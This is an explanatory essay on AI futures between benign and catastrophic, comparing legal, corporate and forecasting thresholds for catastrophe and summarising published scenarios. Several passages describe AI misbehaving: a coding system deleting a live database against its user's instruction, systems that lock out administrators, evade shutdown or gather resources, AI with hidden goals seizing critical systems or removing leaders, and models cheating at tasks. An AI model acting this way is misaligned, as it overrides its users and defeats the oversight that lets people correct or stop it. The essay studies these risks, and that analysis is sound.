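# Could rapid AI progress make the world unstable or weird without causing a catastrophe?

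## What does "unstable or weird" mean, and where does catastrophe begin?

Many possible futures are intermediate outcomes, in which AI does large-scale harm or causes upheaval, but most people survive and societies can still recover. Examples include mass job loss, financial crises, political unrest, cyberattacks that keep hospitals and ports offline, and tension or war between states. These outcomes fall between the two that debate about AI's long-term effects often focuses on. In one, AI raises living standards and society adjusts, much as it did to electricity. In the other, AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future away from people.

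People often call such futures "unstable" or "weird." The two words describe different conditions, and a society could be one without being the other.

### Instability and weirdness

The world is unstable when shocks come often or hard enough that prices, jobs, governments or relations between states stop returning to normal. Every society has shocks, such as market falls and changes of government. Whether they cause instability depends on how long recovery takes compared with the time between shocks. Suppose a hospital network needs six weeks to restore its records and finances after a cyberattack. It can work normally for most of the year if attacks come annually, but if they come monthly, it never recovers from one before the next arrives, and the damage accumulates even if the attacks get no worse. A single severe shock can also cause instability if it destroys the means of recovery,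 for instance by bankrupting the insurers who would have paid for repairs.

AI could reduce stability by making shocks more frequent or more severe, but it could also help by shortening repair times, since defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find security flaws.

A world is weird when it is so unlike the past that people can no longer use experience to predict what will happen. People in it might be rich and safe, but a student could not judge whether a degree would pay off, and an insurer would have no record of past losses to price a policy from. Some economists and AI specialists already expect a version of this. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of the respondents who expected the fastest growth wrote that US gross domestic product (GDP) might stop being a relevant indicator. They were unsure whether economic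 expansion into space would count as American output. Others thought the United States might no longer exist.

A country that has an ordinary bank run every few months is unstable, but it isn't weird, because everybody there knows what a bank run is. If machines managed most of a country's companies while prices and elections stayed calm, that country would be weird but still stable. The median economist in the same survey predicted something fairly close to this second case. Asked to imagine AI that could do the job of a highly competent chief executive by 2030, that economist predicted annual US growth of 3.5%, a rate the country has not exceeded over any ten-year period since 1992–2001, though with a smaller share of people in the workforce.

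### The pace of AI and three scenarios for 2030

Recent events give a sense of the current speed. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revised its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on dangerous capabilities, with "future models more capable than those we have today" in mind. Such a model arrived within seventeen months. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity, a level it had never given a model before. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, which puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Online crime has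 also grown quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites losses reported to the FBI of nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. Those totals cover all cyber-enabled crime, with or without AI, so they are weak evidence about AI itself. The Astra rating is better evidence, but it is the company's own judgement and concerns one skill.

Forecasters need something broader than one skill, so the institute wrote three descriptions of what AI might be able to do in 2030. It uses them in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts).

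In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers and nothing more.

In the moderate scenario, AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories, finish coding tasks that would take a person five days, write high-quality novels and handle complex business roles. Robots can navigate a home and do basic tasks there.

In the rapid scenario, AI creates transformative technologies on its own, outperforms every software engineer, writes award-winning songs and novels, and performs like a highly competent chief executive. Robots can move easily through any home, work there faster and more reliably than people, and do every task in autonomous factories.

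The moderate and rapid scenarios differ largely in how much humans supervise AI. In a semi-autonomous laboratory, people still make some of the decisions. Progress may also be uneven, with AI that is excellent at hacking but robots that are still clumsy. The survey allows for this by asking which scenario the world will most closely match.

All three scenarios describe only what AI can do, not how many firms will use it, who will own it or whether anyone will get hurt. Some economists surveyed by Forecasting Research Institute researchers pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity. The national accounts could still look fairly ordinary in 2030 even if AI's abilities matched the rapid scenario. Even the moderate scenario could be badly unstable if the business roles that AI took over were concentrated in a few regions or professions.

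### Where legislators, companies and forecasters draw the line

There is no agreed point at which harm from AI becomes a catastrophe. People have set numerical thresholds for different purposes, and those thresholds differ by several orders of magnitude.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a transparency law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

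Size is not enough, however. The incident must also involve the model in one of these kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

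The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and does not count a fall in the value of equity as property damage.

These conditions matter more than the numbers. If AI led employers to dismiss five million people in a year, or automated trading wiped $3 trillion off share prices, neither event would be a catastrophe in California's sense, because neither would involve a weapon, a listed crime or an escape from control. The share losses would not count in any case. But a theft of $1.1 billion by an unsupervised AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser) would qualify. The legal definition sets a low threshold for size but covers only a few kinds of event, and it excludes most of what people mean by an unstable world, however large the effects.

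New York has adopted California's definition of "catastrophic risk". The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the state's legislature first passed it, used the term "critical harm". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, this meant killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or doing $1 billion or more of damage to "rights in money or property". An amendment replaced that term with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as California's law, as well as the same list of conduct and exclusion of equity. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.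 Halving the number of victims made the human test easier to meet, but the amendment may have made the financial test harder to meet, because "rights in money or property" is arguably a wider category than damaged or lost property.

OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold high to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its safety work also covers lesser harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. It is rewriting the Preparedness Framework,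 so the higher threshold could change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of May and June 2026 sets two further thresholds. It defines a major harm event as an AI-driven event, including an accident, that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The routes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The survey defines a "global catastrophe" as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is about 820 million deaths.

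These thresholds weigh human harm against money very differently. California treats $1 billion as equivalent to 50 victims, or $20 million each. For a LEAP major harm event, the ratio is $2 billion per death, so deaths would probably trigger it long before financial losses did. One airliner crash that investigators traced to an AI error would probably be enough. An event can therefore qualify as a "major harm event" while being much less severe than the name suggests.

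### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control is the family of AI disasters in which people can no longer direct or stop a system, and its definitions also differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large international group of experts, refers to systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A coding system once deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers that case, but the report's does not, because the user could easily regain control.

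For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a dollar estimate and plotted them by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence. They defined persistence as how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it is still spreading, which excludes the difficulty of cleaning up afterwards.

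The result is a division into three degrees:

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. The deleted database belongs here.
- *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can contain it, perhaps at enormous cost.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be. Human extinction is the main case.

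The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is set at a cost of about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least that much. The line between bounded and strict loss of control is existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. There is no agreed estimate of what that would cost, so the line's position on the graph is only illustrative.

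Eight of the 12 scenarios count as bounded and four as strict. The bounded ones are two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, and one case each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and mass manipulation. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, but recovery is slow. This is an intermediate outcome almost by definition. So when writers on loss of control get specific, they mostly describe disasters that societies could survive.

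This is a count of what people have written, though, and doesn't measure likelihood, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. They also concede that extinction may be over-represented because it is easy to price. They had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the graph. This puts every scenario on a single diagonal line, so the graph can't show a harm that is mild but permanent. They also left out human disempowerment, the gradual passing of decisions from people to machines, as too uncertain, which is a large omission for anyone interested in weird futures.

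### Three past disasters against each threshold

Three familiar events make the differences easier to see. Suppose that an AI system had shipped the faulty update behind the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, that AI lenders and traders had caused the 2008 financial crisis, and that an AI model had helped someone design and release the virus that causes Covid-19.

| Threshold | CrowdStrike outage | 2008 financial crisis | Covid-19 |
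|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature and New York State Senate: catastrophic risk | Only if the AI had attacked or evaded control, and then arguable | Only if AI fraud drove it, and then arguable | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute: major harm event | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: severe harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues: degree of loss of control | Bounded, barely | Bounded | Bounded |
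| Forecasting Research Institute: more than 10% of people dead within five years | No | No | No |

In the CrowdStrike outage, a defective update from a security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion. That is more than five times California's figure, but much of it was lost business, which may not count as lost property. The update was also an honest mistake, not a cyberattack or theft. If an AI had sent it after escaping its developer's control, the outage would meet the conduct condition, but lawyers could still dispute whether the losses count. The $5.4 billion is about one-eighteenth of the threshold for a major harm event, and no authority has attributed 50 deaths to the outage.

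On the loss-of-control graph, the outage falls just inside the bounded zone. Its $5.4 billion loss scores 66, and the zone's lower boundary of $1.4 billion scores 62. The scale is logarithmic: a loss of *D* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $550 trillion scores 100 and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The result is slightly odd because, by the paper's description of persistence, the outage looks more like a deviation. CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file within about an hour and a half, which stopped the spread, and most of the cost came from repairing machines that had already crashed. The score doesn't reflect persistence because it is based only on the estimated dollar loss.

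Whether the 2008 crisis would count as a catastrophe depends mainly on the conduct conditions. The US Government Accountability Office put the loss of American output between a few trillion dollars and more than $10 trillion. That is well above OpenAI's threshold, and above the major harm threshold too if lost output counts as damage. Under SB 53, a crisis that built up over years is hardly a single incident, and falling share prices do not count. The strongest argument that it met the legal definition would rest on mortgage fraud, since the statute includes theft by false pretences. A prosecutor would still need to show that an AI had carried out the deception without human oversight.

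Covid-19 passes every threshold except the last, the death of 10% of the world's population. A pandemic like it would meet California's conduct condition if an AI model had given expert help with a biological weapon that caused it, and one release could count as one incident. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is hundreds of thousands of times California's threshold of 50. But that is about 0.2% of the world's population, so the pandemic would have had to be roughly fifty times deadlier to reach 10%. On the loss-of-control graph, Covid-19 scores about 89, using the International Monetary Fund's estimate of $13.8 trillion in lost output. The financial crisis, at $10 trillion, scores 88. The scores are a point apart despite very different death tolls, which is a good reason not to rely on dollars alone.

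The width of the middle range thus depends almost entirely on how catastrophe is defined. If catastrophe starts at 50 deaths, a pandemic like Covid-19 is far past the threshold, and so is any sizeable attack with a weapon that AI helped to make. If it starts at the death of 10% of humanity, the middle range includes all three disasters and the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the people then alive. Forecasts also depend heavily on the definition. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, but only a 5% chance of a global AI catastrophe by then, even if progress is rapid. Two people could both cite that survey on the chance of an "AI catastrophe" and seem to disagree by a factor of twelve because they meant different events.

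The same event could be both a catastrophe and an intermediate outcome. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would pass every numerical threshold, but most people would survive it and societies might rebuild. The legal thresholds can also miss instability caused by many smaller incidents, because they apply to one incident at a time. Thirty cyberattacks in a year, each destroying $900 million of property, would cost a country $27 billion, though none would reach California's threshold. If the damage from each took two months to repair, the country would have damage from several attacks still unrepaired throughout the year.

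## How have researchers described futures between benign and catastrophic?

Most published descriptions of intermediate outcomes are scenarios, or stories, often dated year by year, about how AI and society might change together. A Brussels think tank, a British government office, three bloggers and a researcher at OpenAI have all written at least one since the start of 2025. The best-known case for a slower and more familiar future is instead an argument by two Princeton computer scientists about how long people take to change the way they work.

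### How scenario writers work

Teams that write scenarios for governments often use a method called morphological analysis. They pick the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict, and give each a few possible values. Then they combine the values in every possible way, discard the contradictory combinations, and write stories about the remaining ones that seem worth policymakers' attention.

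The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five stories based on a set that the office developed with more than 70 experts in 2023. The office started with five uncertainties (AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its adoption, and geopolitics) and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the stories, added job displacement as a sixth uncertainty, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. The scores are relative, so a capability score of 1 in 2030 still means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

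*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has ten endings. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the centre also published the scenarios as a paper, *Advanced AI*. The team started with 25 factors and kept nine that could each change a major decision and didn't merely follow from one another. They treated each factor as true or false, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. This allows 2⁹ = 512 worlds. The team ruled out a quarter of them with one assumption, that the United States and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could already speed up its own development.

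These rules are judgements, and some are weaker than others. The Centre for Future Generations also ruled out worlds without a safety agreement in which one developer leads all others by a year but the best American developer leads the best Chinese one by less than a year. Those two conditions conflict only if the leading developer is American, so both could be true if it were Chinese.

This procedure doesn't produce probabilities. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its report, and the centre considered assigning them but decided not to. Scenario writers also choose stories for their usefulness, which forecasters can't do. The centre left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download and alter) cause no large-scale harm, because its staff thought policymakers had more to learn from worlds where people misuse the models. They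 didn't think the omitted worlds were unlikely. The share of grim endings in such a set therefore doesn't show how likely a grim ending is.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. The British scenarios assume that the UK government doesn't react, so that officials can use them to test policies. A real government would respond to mass unemployment, whether well or badly.

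### Slow diffusion and familiar disruption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI and that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. A normal technology can still have large effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide AI's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users experiment, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, habits and organisations adapt, which in software might mean programs tailored to each person. A laboratory can greatly speed up the first stage without much affecting the last. Where mistakes have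 serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades, because institutions and regulators limit the pace. They also think benchmark and exam scores predict economic impact poorly, because they measure progress in methods rather than the usefulness of products.

One of Narayanan's examples, quoted by O'Reilly, concerns the ChatGPT models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying users used them on a given day before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Yet the Government Office for Science cites figures showing that ChatGPT itself grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. People adopted the product quickly but mostly didn't use its most capable models. This supports Narayanan on depth of use, but it also counts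 against the view that every stage of adoption will be slow.

The main question is whether competition can overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In one of the British scenarios, companies built around AI from the start take customers from older firms, which then accept legal risks they had previously refused. If that happened in medicine or finance, a lag of decades could shrink to years.

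A slow future could still be unpleasant. The AI risks that Narayanan and Kapoor list include heavy job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter much more than the catastrophic ones. Most of the risks listed here would fall outside the legal definitions of catastrophe in California and New York.

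In a July 2026 keynote at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*) said the framework was still correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The usual candidate for a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation builds a better successor. Narayanan said he isn't losing sleep over it. He had also told O'Reilly that, if it came, he didn't expect it to be an exception to the usual pattern of slow diffusion. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the essay, raises this possibility when he asks what happens if the essay is wrong.

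The two camps agree on some forecasts and precautions. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years and may then wipe out humanity. Both sides agreed that AI may still fail at routine tasks through at least 2029, even with an economic impact comparable to the internet's. They also want governments to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement, the event most likely to prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong.

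Their thesis is hard to test with any single product. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, they complained about readers who adopted it because GPT-5 disappointed them. The same complaint applies to anyone who abandons it because OpenAI's Astra received a Critical rating for cybersecurity. The rating is evidence about what AI can do, but the thesis is mainly about how fast the rest of society changes.

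### The same AI in different societies

The British scenarios come in pairs that share a level of AI but differ in almost everything else. The office gave four of them these scores for 2030:

| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
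| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code but still can't be trusted with open-ended work, and the job losses fall mainly on junior staff. Voters face a flood of synthetic media and persuasive bots before elections, but cyber defence mostly keeps up with attack. A fall in AI share prices slows British growth without causing a recession, whereas in Citrini Research's 2026 story the automation of office work leads to a credit crisis.

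Open Frontier describes an unstable world in which AI is only as capable as in Slow Burn, but open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones. Businesses can adapt the open models cheaply, and criminals can remove their safeguards. Governments and gangs run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of a system entirely, and it gathers resources, evades shutdown and causes service outages. Conflict in East Asia has already cut the supply of chips.

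In Augmented Growth, AI can do most tasks a remote worker could by 2030. People still check most of its work, partly because law and custom require it and partly because computing power is scarce. Firms use AI to produce more with their existing staff, so unemployment stays level and real wages grow as they did in the early 2000s.

In Transformation Economy, AI of the same ability arrives in 2029 and employers use it to replace people. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market. British unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, often worse ones. Productivity rises sharply, but growth gains almost nothing because profits go abroad and people without wages buy less. Tax revenue falls as welfare costs rise, and AI becomes the issue that decides elections. The AI systems generally do what their operators want, and the upheaval comes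 from employers acting on ordinary commercial incentives.

The pairs show that even a perfect forecast of AI's capability would leave a lot about 2030 unknown. They can't prove that access, ownership or law would matter as much as the pairs suggest, because the office set the scores before writing the stories.

In the fifth scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029. The United States controls access to this AI and China is close behind, so both neglect safety. AI systems with concealed goals have gained significant control over critical systems and could cause severe harm. The scenario is set in 2030, before anyone knows whether they will, so it might or might not be the start of a catastrophe by any threshold.

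### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations also based its scenarios on how fast AI progresses and how many developers share the lead. Its staff concluded that no future would be business as usual, because wider use of existing AI would be enough to change work and culture.

Plateau is the slowest of the five scenarios. High-quality training data runs short, AI agents lose track of what they are doing during long tasks, and investors stop paying for ever-larger models. By 2027 most developers are making smaller, cheaper models for particular languages and trades. One leading company then bets on a last huge training run, and the scenario branches from there.

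If the run disappoints, AI shares collapse and many start-ups close, in what the centre calls a "bright winter". People get time to adapt, doctors learn to cross-check AI's advice, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool.

If the run succeeds, the result is "decentralised mayhem":

1. Within four months a rival releases an open-weight model nearly as good, with safeguards meant to survive tampering.
2. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the safeguards without making the model any worse, and uncensored copies spread.
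3. Hackers use them for ransomware attacks on shops, logistics networks and local governments. The attacks aren't clever, but there are too many for small organisations to handle.
4. The public turns on the whole AI industry, and governments ban open publication of models above a certain size. Nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.
5. By mid-2029 attacks and defences reach a balance, and small firms have to pay AI companies for protection.

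In this kind of future, people survive and institutions recover, but people don't go back to living as they did before. Society becomes stable again, with permanently higher costs and less trust.

In the other scenarios, the danger comes from whoever holds the most capable systems rather than from hackers. In Big AI, a few companies run the software through which people work, shop and talk. The scenario ends either with digital workers driving growth at the expense of human workers, or with companies too powerful for governments to challenge. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development, which then either continues under licence or pauses until competition breaks the pause. In Arms Race, rivalry between the United States and China leads either to war, with an invasion of Taiwan, or to a long standoff between blocs. The centre's staff first assumed that the race would end in open conflict,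 but added the standoff after outside experts argued that states might prefer patience.

Take-off is the strangest scenario. By late 2028 AI does almost all of the leading companies' research, and by 2030 it runs whole organisations while human executives approve its recommendations. Terrorists release an engineered virus at an airport in 2029, and only cancelled flights and a strict lockdown prevent an epidemic. In the better ending, economies grow by more than 10% a year, factories make goods that nobody understands, and AI systems occasionally divert resources to mathematics they like. In the worse ending, AI systems with conflicting hidden goals remove political leaders and then build a joint successor, which keeps people in comfortable enclaves that they can't leave.

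### Two stories of a weird world

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote an early story of this kind in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. *The next decades might be wild* assumes steadily more capable AI, weak regulation and a public that forgets quickly. In the 2020s a hedge fund's AI spreads smears to move share prices and ruins a pension fund. In the 2030s hackers publish a company's drug-design model, someone uses it to make a pathogen, and about 1,000 people die after its release in Dubai. That is twenty times California's threshold for deaths, yet in the story no government passes a major law and the media turn to other stories within a week. AI systems start doing things that investigators usually can't explain. By 2040 the world economy is growing at 10% a year, and humanity's fate depends on whether researchers can make AI that reliably acts in people's interest.

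In April 2023 Hobbhahn added that he now expected many of the events he had predicted for the 2030s to happen before 2030. He later wrote *Catastrophe through Chaos*, about how this sort of disorder could end in disaster.

Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) wrote the most detailed story of a future between the extremes, *A Medium Scenario*, in response to the *AI 2027* team's request for alternative timelines. They call a future "low" if new AI has little effect and "high" if superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction. In a "medium" future, AI has large effects but never becomes superintelligent. They think a medium or high future is nearly certain within five to ten years.

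Everything in their story depends on one assumption. AI becomes reliable and learns to work for long stretches, but its general intelligence stalls just below that of the smartest few per cent of people. It can do most jobs, though it can't take over the world or speed up AI research by much. American unemployment then rises in steps:

- It reaches 6% in the winter of 2026–27, after hiring for office work has already dropped by more than two-thirds.
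- It passes 10% in January 2028. The government sends every adult $2,000, and repeats the payment three times before the November election.
- It reaches 15% in February 2029, and Congress passes a basic income of $1,000 a month.
- It reaches a quarter of the workforce by the end of 2029, with humanoid robots now taking manual jobs and the economy growing by 20% a year.

Meanwhile, a social network filled with AI-made videos and AI companions takes up most people's free time. Its owner helps one candidate win the 2028 election by selling him unusually effective personalised adverts. By 2035 a small group of companies and politicians holds power, medicine advances three times as fast as in the mid-2020s, and ordinary people are comfortable, idle and mostly online. No catastrophe has happened, and the worst attack blacked out an area the size of Nevada for two days.

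In this story, the late 2020s are unstable and the 2030s are weird but calm. However, Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues also describe the birth rate falling to nearly 0.1 children per woman. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, so each generation would be roughly a twentieth the size of the one before. The Centre for Future Generations' enclaves also shrink, with 220 million people left in 2196. Both declines could fail to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a global catastrophe, because it is based on deaths and these declines come mostly from low birth rates.

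The ceiling on intelligence is the weakest part of the scenario. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues support it mainly by pointing out that nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations, which superintelligence would presumably have helped to spread across the galaxy. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why progress should stop just short of the cleverest humans, as their scenario requires.

### Barak's "hot mess"

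All these stories have a recognisable main cause, such as open-weight models, unemployment or an arms race. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and is a professor at Harvard, suspects that a real failure wouldn't. In July 2026 Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, imagined that the arrival of AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) had gone very badly for the United States or humanity, and asked how. He writes in a personal capacity and means any year from 2030 to 2040. He sorts the possibilities into five families, which can overlap:

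- catastrophic misuse, through cyberattacks or through biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- misaligned AI that escapes control, and disempowers people or harms them on a huge scale;
- concentration of power in a few people, either through extreme inequality or because someone uses AI to turn a democracy into an autocracy;
- a geopolitical shift that lets authoritarian countries dominate democracies;
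- a "hot mess", in which many factors add up and none stands out as the cause.

Barak questions whether several of the first four could be the sole cause. He expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it makes fixing bugs cheap and could give even a small hospital a virtual security team that works all night. He is less sure about biological weapons.

On loss of control, Barak argues that current models show only "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at a task or pursue it too eagerly, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. (The term is unrelated to the "bounded" loss of control that Stix and colleagues describe.) If Barak is right, companies can use one AI to monitor another without worrying that the two will collude. He admits this could change as models improve.

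He thinks people would not tolerate a permanent underclass as long as they could still vote. He takes the threat to democracy more seriously, partly because an AI system ordered to pursue a government's opponents would not leak, resign or blow the whistle.

Barak compares the remaining family, the hot mess, to the First World War, in which structural tensions and one trigger produced a four-year global conflict that nobody meant to start. The causes he lists are mostly milder versions of those in the other families. Small AI accidents frighten people, inequality and disinformation wear down trust, and policy swings between rushing AI out and banning it. Nuclear powers may fear that new defences will soon make their arsenals useless, which gives them a reason to use the weapons first.

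He sketches one possible path. People blame AI for job losses, fairly or not, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers, and inequality widens. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, which leaves the best AI inside laboratories and security agencies. Rumours about these hidden systems spread, fuelled by one or two cases of a system acting in the outside world without permission. China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme. Finally, one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

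AI misbehaves or is used by an attacker at only two points in this sequence. The other steps are human reactions, several of which are attempts to make AI safer or fairer. Better-behaved AI would therefore remove some of the triggers but not most of the human reactions that follow. Nearly the whole sequence falls between benign and catastrophic, and it could stop at any stage before the last.

Barak says he is only guessing that a bad transition would be a hot mess, and he thinks it more likely than not that things will go well. His categories also favour the guess, because he describes the hot mess as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above", which is broad enough to include a large share of bad futures almost whatever happened. His job at OpenAI is also relevant, because he warns against keeping the best models for a trusted few, a policy that would lose the company customers,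 though he also recognises a real trade-off between controlling AI and distributing it.

### Which predictions have come due

Only a few of the dated predictions have faced a test so far, and the results are mixed.

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues expected a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in November 2025. Anthropic released a new Claude that month, but it scored about 38%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50% in December, so the prediction named the wrong company but was off by only weeks. They also expected a thinly disguised OpenAI to launch a social app for AI-made content in the winter of 2025–26. OpenAI launched one, called Sora, in September 2025. These predictions about products were easier to make than the ones about society, which can only now be checked. They expected office hiring to collapse this autumn and unemployment to reach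 6% this winter.

The early years of Plateau already look wrong. The centre's staff imagined that agents in 2026 would still struggle with long tasks and that progress would flatten further by the end of the year. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that by February 2026 the leading model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take skilled people about 12 hours. The measurements don't cover messier kinds of work, but together with the Astra rating they are hard to reconcile with a plateau. Progress could still level off later.

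Hobbhahn revised his dates within four months. The British scenarios mostly diverge from 2028 onwards. The claim about routine failures covers the period to at least 2029, and Barak gives no checkable dates.

| Future | Speed of progress | Who holds control | Main harm | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor: normal technology | Fast in laboratories, slow in use | People and existing institutions | Inequality, surveillance, job loss in some occupations | AI as ordinary as electricity |
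| Government Office for Science: Slow Burn | Slows after 2028 | Competing companies, with the US narrowly ahead | Falling share prices, distrust of information | Modest change by 2030 |
| Open Frontier | Slows after 2028 | Many companies and countries | Cyberattacks and rogue systems | Rival US and Chinese spheres |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Several US companies, with people checking the work | Lost skills and dependence on AI | Economic boom, steady employment |
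| Transformation Economy | Continues | Two US companies | Unemployment at recession level | Rich owners, divided public |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | The US, and increasingly AI systems | Misaligned AI in critical systems | Unresolved in 2030 |
| Centre for Future Generations: Plateau | Levels off, or briefly recovers | Many developers | Automated hacking | Ordinary useful AI, or constant vigilance |
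| Big AI | Steady | A few companies | Loss of workers' and governments' power | Digital workforce, or firms beyond challenge |
| Diplomacy | Fast until a major incident | States acting together | The incident, then a fragile pause | Licensed progress, or a new race |
| Arms Race | Fast | US and Chinese governments | War or lasting hostility | Conflict over Taiwan, or rival blocs |
| Take-off | Very fast | AI systems, in practice | People lose control | Abundance, or enclaves |
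| Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues: medium | Fast, then stalls near human level | A few companies and their political allies | Mass unemployment and isolation | Comfortable, idle, shrinking population |
| Hobbhahn: wild decades | Accelerates until the 2040s | Large companies, with less and less oversight | Frequent accidents and misuse | Depends on making AI safe |
| Barak: hot mess | AGI within about 15 years | Laboratories and rival governments | Many shocks that add up | Very bad, possibly war |

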